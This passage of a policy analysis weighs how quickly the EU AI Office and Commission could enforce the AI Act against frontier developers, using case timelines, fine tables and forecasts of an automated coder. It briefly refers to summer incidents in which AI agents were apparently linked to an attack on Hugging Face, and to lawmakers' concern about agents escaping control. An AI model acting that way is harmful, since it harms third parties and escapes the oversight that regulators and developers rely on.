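A binding commitment could follow quickly. TikTok's promise to withdraw its rewards programme became binding 105 days after the Commission opened that case. At the same pace, a case opened between 4 December and 31 January would produce a commitment between 19 March and 16 May 2027. This is plausible for the summer's incidents, because both companies have their own good reasons to fix their test environments, and the Commission has already asked what they changed. It could make those changes legally binding with little resistance from the companies.

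A contested order would take longer. Apple changed its rules for app developers 15 months after its case opened, and the same delay here would last until March or April 2028. It may take even longer, because the Commission apparently has to evaluate a model before it can order better protection against systemic risk.

The earlier cases differ by about 15 months in how long they took to reach a fine. The Next Web dates Google's fine under the Digital Markets Act to July 2026, so that case lasted about 28 months. The last two columns assume that the courts will take as long as they did over Google's 2017 fine, on which the General Court ruled after 52 months and the Court of Justice after 86.

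| Model for the case | Months to the fine | Fine | First judgment | Final judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple and Meta | 13 | January or February 2028 | 2032 | 2035 |
| X | 24 | December 2028 or January 2029 | 2033 | 2036 |
| Google | 28 | April or May 2029 | 2033 | 2036 |

The X case still seems the best guide, though a fine for a false or missing answer could come well before any of these dates.

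The judgments could also come sooner. The General Court took eight months to rule on whether TikTok's owner fell under the Digital Markets Act's strictest rules. If a company were fined in early 2028 and appealed two months later, a judgment at that pace would come at the end of 2028. But the court had agreed to an expedited procedure in the TikTok case, which involved no fine and few disputed facts, while a dispute over what counts as an adequate assessment of systemic risk would involve a great many disputed facts.

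### Automated coding in 2027, by 2030 or after 2035

| Test | Automated coder in 2027 | In 2028 to 2030 | After 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers in force | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless lawmakers change them |
| Regular reports from every leading developer | From most | Possibly | Probably |
| Reports checked | A few at best | Probably, for the leading models | Probably as routine |
| Defect corrected | Possibly | Probably | Very probably |
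| Sanction upheld | No | Probably not | Probably, though the final appeal may still be open |

Kokotajlo's August median for an automated coder was November 2027, and in its November update the AI Futures Project predicts even faster progress. A company's newest model could, for example, take over the company's coding in June 2027, and the company could sell a version of it in September.

The AI Office would probably have received notice of the training run months earlier, including a figure for the compute used. The last report on the previous model should have described plans for the next six months, perhaps vaguely. The first full account would be due at the September release or up to three weeks after it, so the Office would learn the details about three months after the event.

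The Office could do better by asking. OpenAI and Anthropic answered its November questions within four weeks, so they could answer a question sent in July in August, a month before the release. The Office might also hear from an employee. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) explains that the Office's whistleblower tool lets engineers and contractors stay anonymous while they answer follow-up questions. The tool could matter a lot in 2027, because an engineer would notice that the model had taken over long before a lawyer wrote it into a report.

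Once the Office found out, it could do little. It could demand access, begin an evaluation and alert the Commission's leadership. If it had grounds, it could also restrict models already on the EU market, but it could not make the company stop using the new one for research. An emergency order would require an apparent breach of the Act, and a company does not breach the Act by automating its own coding. In this case the regime would mainly help by letting European governments know what was happening, which would be useful but would give them little control over it.

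If an automated coder arrives between 2028 and 2030, the Office would be a more experienced regulator by then. Halstead's August median was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, while OpenAI wants an automated researcher by March 2028. By January 2029, a developer that began reporting in August 2026 would have passed four six-monthly update dates. The Office could compare reports over time and across companies, and notice sudden changes that a first report can't show. It could also rerun a company's tests, and companies would take a warning about fines more seriously if it had already imposed one.

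If OpenAI or Anthropic disputes whether the Act covers internal research, and the courts take as long as they did over Google, the first judgment would come in 2032 or 2033. The Commission would then have to supervise companies from 2028 to 2030 without knowing whether it may regulate a model that a company keeps for itself. A company that wanted to resist would have a strong incentive to prolong the case.

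Few of the forecasts give a date after 2035 for automated coding itself, and the Forecasting Research Institute's median of 2050 is for a much broader milestone. But Lifland's August range left a 10% chance that an automated coder would come after October 2070, so a long wait is possible. If automated coding does come after 2035, the AI Office would have a decade of reports, trained evaluators and some case law. It might also have a threshold that catches hundreds of ordinary models, and a staff used to uneventful reports. The Commission would have time to fix those problems, though slow progress would also remove the urgency to do so.

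### Is enforcement too late?

Several critics within the EU think the Commission is moving too slowly. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported criticism of both the pace and the resources of enforcement. According to La Gazette France, Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament and one of the Act's main architects, says the law was written with agents escaping control in mind but doubts that the AI Office has the capacity to apply it. He and three other members also want to close what they call gaps in the law, including its exemption for research and testing.

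The enforcement record of a related law supports them. In *Finish the job. Enforce the Digital Markets Act* (2026), European entrepreneurs and investors told von der Leyen that the promise to enforce that act was "still largely unkept" 28 months after the largest platforms had to comply.

Delay is a bigger problem in AI cases because the technology under investigation changes so fast. The table shows how much longer the tasks AI can complete would get during a case.

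| Length of case | Growth if doubling takes 4 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 13 months | 9.5 times | 3.6 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | 11 times |
| 28 months | 128 times | 16 times |

The larger numbers are not very reliable, but even at the slower rate, a fine that took as long as the one against X would apply to a model that was by then far behind the best ones.

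The critics are right that fines will come too late to serve as an early warning, though a fine for a 2026 model can still improve how companies assess their 2028 models, since the same company policies usually cover both. Requests for information are better suited to early warning because the Commission can make them before it has proved anything and get answers in weeks. For these requests, choosing the right questions is a bigger problem than timing.

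### Do reports and the threat of fines already work?

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in October that the rules suit the situation well. The Commission also said that several companies, which it did not name, had already complied with its demands. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who co-chairs its AI monitoring group, said the EU had already legislated for loss-of-control scenarios, according to 24 Chasa.

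There is decent evidence for their view. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the summer's incidents before the public knew and the Commission could fine anyone. On 31 July, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had set out how its safety work follows the Code. Peter Van Dyck, a partner at the law firm A&O Shearman, told Sifted journalist Coulter that the new powers were causing American AI companies "significant concern".

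The Digital Services Act offers a precedent. None of the Commission's early cases under that law ended in a fine within the first year, but Christoph argues that platforms took the law more seriously once they saw formal requests and published findings. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam likewise expects more corrective orders than large fines at first under the AI rules. He thinks an order to stop using a system until its owner can prove compliance could hurt more than a fine.

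But deterrence works best on breaches that a regulator is likely to find. Take a developer with a turnover of €30 billion, which could face a fine of up to €900 million. If it thinks that the Commission has a one-in-ten chance of discovering and proving a breach, the expected cost is:

0.1 × €900 million = €90 million

The threat of fines probably does most to enforce the duties that matter least to early warning. A company that believed it was a few months from automating its research might well pay a €90 million fine to keep that quiet, but it would be foolish to skip its public summary of training data, because anyone can see when that is missing.

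The summer's disclosures are also weaker evidence than they look. Hugging Face had already said publicly that it was attacked, and OpenAI could expect someone to connect the attack to its agents. A gain in research ability has no victim who could reveal it. The Commission's supporters can fairly answer that the companies could have delayed sending the information, and that a working relationship makes the next disclosure easier. But the claim that the law works would be more convincing if the Commission named a practice that a company had changed.

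### What could hurried enforcement cost?

In November 2025, 73 scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw a statement that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026. They said the statement rested on technology executives' marketing and that such hype could lead to harmful policy changes, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, one of the signatories, told the Irish broadcaster RTÉ that leaders of EU institutions have a responsibility to citizens. The scientists objected to bad evidence rather than to enforcement, but their point also applies to a regulator that acts on a forecast.

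In July 2025, the heads of 44 large European companies asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act, saying that unclear and overlapping rules threatened Europe's competitiveness, according to CGTN's *Top European companies urge European Commission to halt AI Act* (2025). If such a pause had applied to the Commission's powers over models, those powers would have started in August 2028, after several of the dates that forecasters now give for automated coding.

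The most serious risk of haste is legal. If the Commission rushed out an order against an internal model in 2027 and the General Court annulled it, the judgment might exclude internal models from the Act altogether. The Commission would then have lost the argument permanently because it chose a weak case. Hurried evaluations also give more people access to model weights, and a small office working on two urgent cases in 2027 has less time to read everyone else's reports.

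Weijdema's point about orders also applies here. A company gets its money back if a mistaken fine is overturned, but it doesn't get back the customers it lost while an order kept its model off the market.

This objection applies mainly to orders and fines, and hardly at all to requests for information. If the forecasts are wrong, asking a company for its own figures on how much of its research AI does will have taken a few weeks of staff time. The evidence has also improved since the scientists wrote. METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled is uncertain and partly redacted, but it is not marketing. It seems reasonable for the Commission to request information early and often based on forecasts, and to issue orders only when it has evidence of a breach.

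### Which proposals could take effect before 2028?

SaferAI and other groups called in July 2026 for early use of the powers, which would need no new law. They argued that the regime's credibility depended on penalties in appropriate cases. Touzet, who expects the first three to six months to set the tone, told Soares that the groups wanted their call on record before the first decisions. She suggested starting with cyber risks, without ignoring biological weapons or loss of control just because there had been no visible warning. CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia, lists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the signatories of what appears to be the same letter. The European Data Protection Board and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights have also called for strong enforcement of AI rules, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

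The Commission has followed some of this advice. It made requests in August and may open proceedings within Touzet's six months. Christoph proposed asking every signatory of the Code to show how it meets its commitments, which would give the Office a baseline. The August questions on security and monitoring came close to this, but they left out automated research. The Office could add questions about it in January 2027, which is the easiest improvement available.

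Meeting the demands of the open letter of November 2026 would take more work. According to Uuk, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain want the Commission to follow up its requests by using its other powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. They also want it to verify what developers declare.

Some verification could begin in 2027. Once it has the staff and computers, the Office could rerun a sample of a company's reported tests, but only if the company's earlier answers were insufficient or the Office is investigating a systemic risk. Checking claims about training computation would be harder, because most of the data centres are in the United States and the Commission has no power to inspect premises in cases about AI models. It could compare a company's estimate with the company's internal records, but the company supplies both.

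The letter's third request, that the EU back Canada's proposed Technology Stability Board for AI, depends on other governments. The EU already supports an initiative by Finland and Norway, with 20 other signatories, for an international body to monitor AI safety. Without American cooperation, such a body is unlikely to see much inside the leading companies before 2028.

A review of the Code could fix several gaps in reporting, for example by requiring companies to measure how much of their research AI does. The Commission must review the Code at least every two years, so if the period runs from publication, the first review is due by July 2027. Drafting the original took a little over nine months, from the opening meeting on 30 September 2024 to 10 July 2025. At that speed, a revision that began in July 2027 would be ready around April 2028, and companies would then have to decide whether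 to sign it. The Commission would need to begin by March 2027 to finish by the end of that year.

The Office could act more quickly by publishing a document on automated research that lists the figures it expects from signatories in a Model Report. In October it published a similar document on the Code's Commitment 8, which covers who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk (the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026)). That document analyses how companies should interpret the commitment and includes a checklist for dividing up responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking risks. A document on automated research would not bind anyone, but a company that ignored it would invite a formal request for the same figures.

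Closing the gap for internal models would probably require amending the Act. The original law took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. The July 2026 amendment took only eight months, so a new one proposed by April 2027 could in principle be law by the end of that year. But the 2026 amendment mostly gave companies more time, which they had asked for, and both companies and Washington would fight this one. Lawmakers may also prefer to wait for the Commission's evaluation of whether the AI Office has sufficient powers, which the Act as adopted in 2024 requires by August 2028.

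In September, von der Leyen said she wanted to bring together the companies building the most advanced models to support the industry's efforts to slow development. The companies have no obligation to slow down, but a one-year slowdown would move the forecast arrival of an automated coder from November 2027 to November 2028. That is after the earliest projected fine, and the EU's testers could by then have been working for a year or more.
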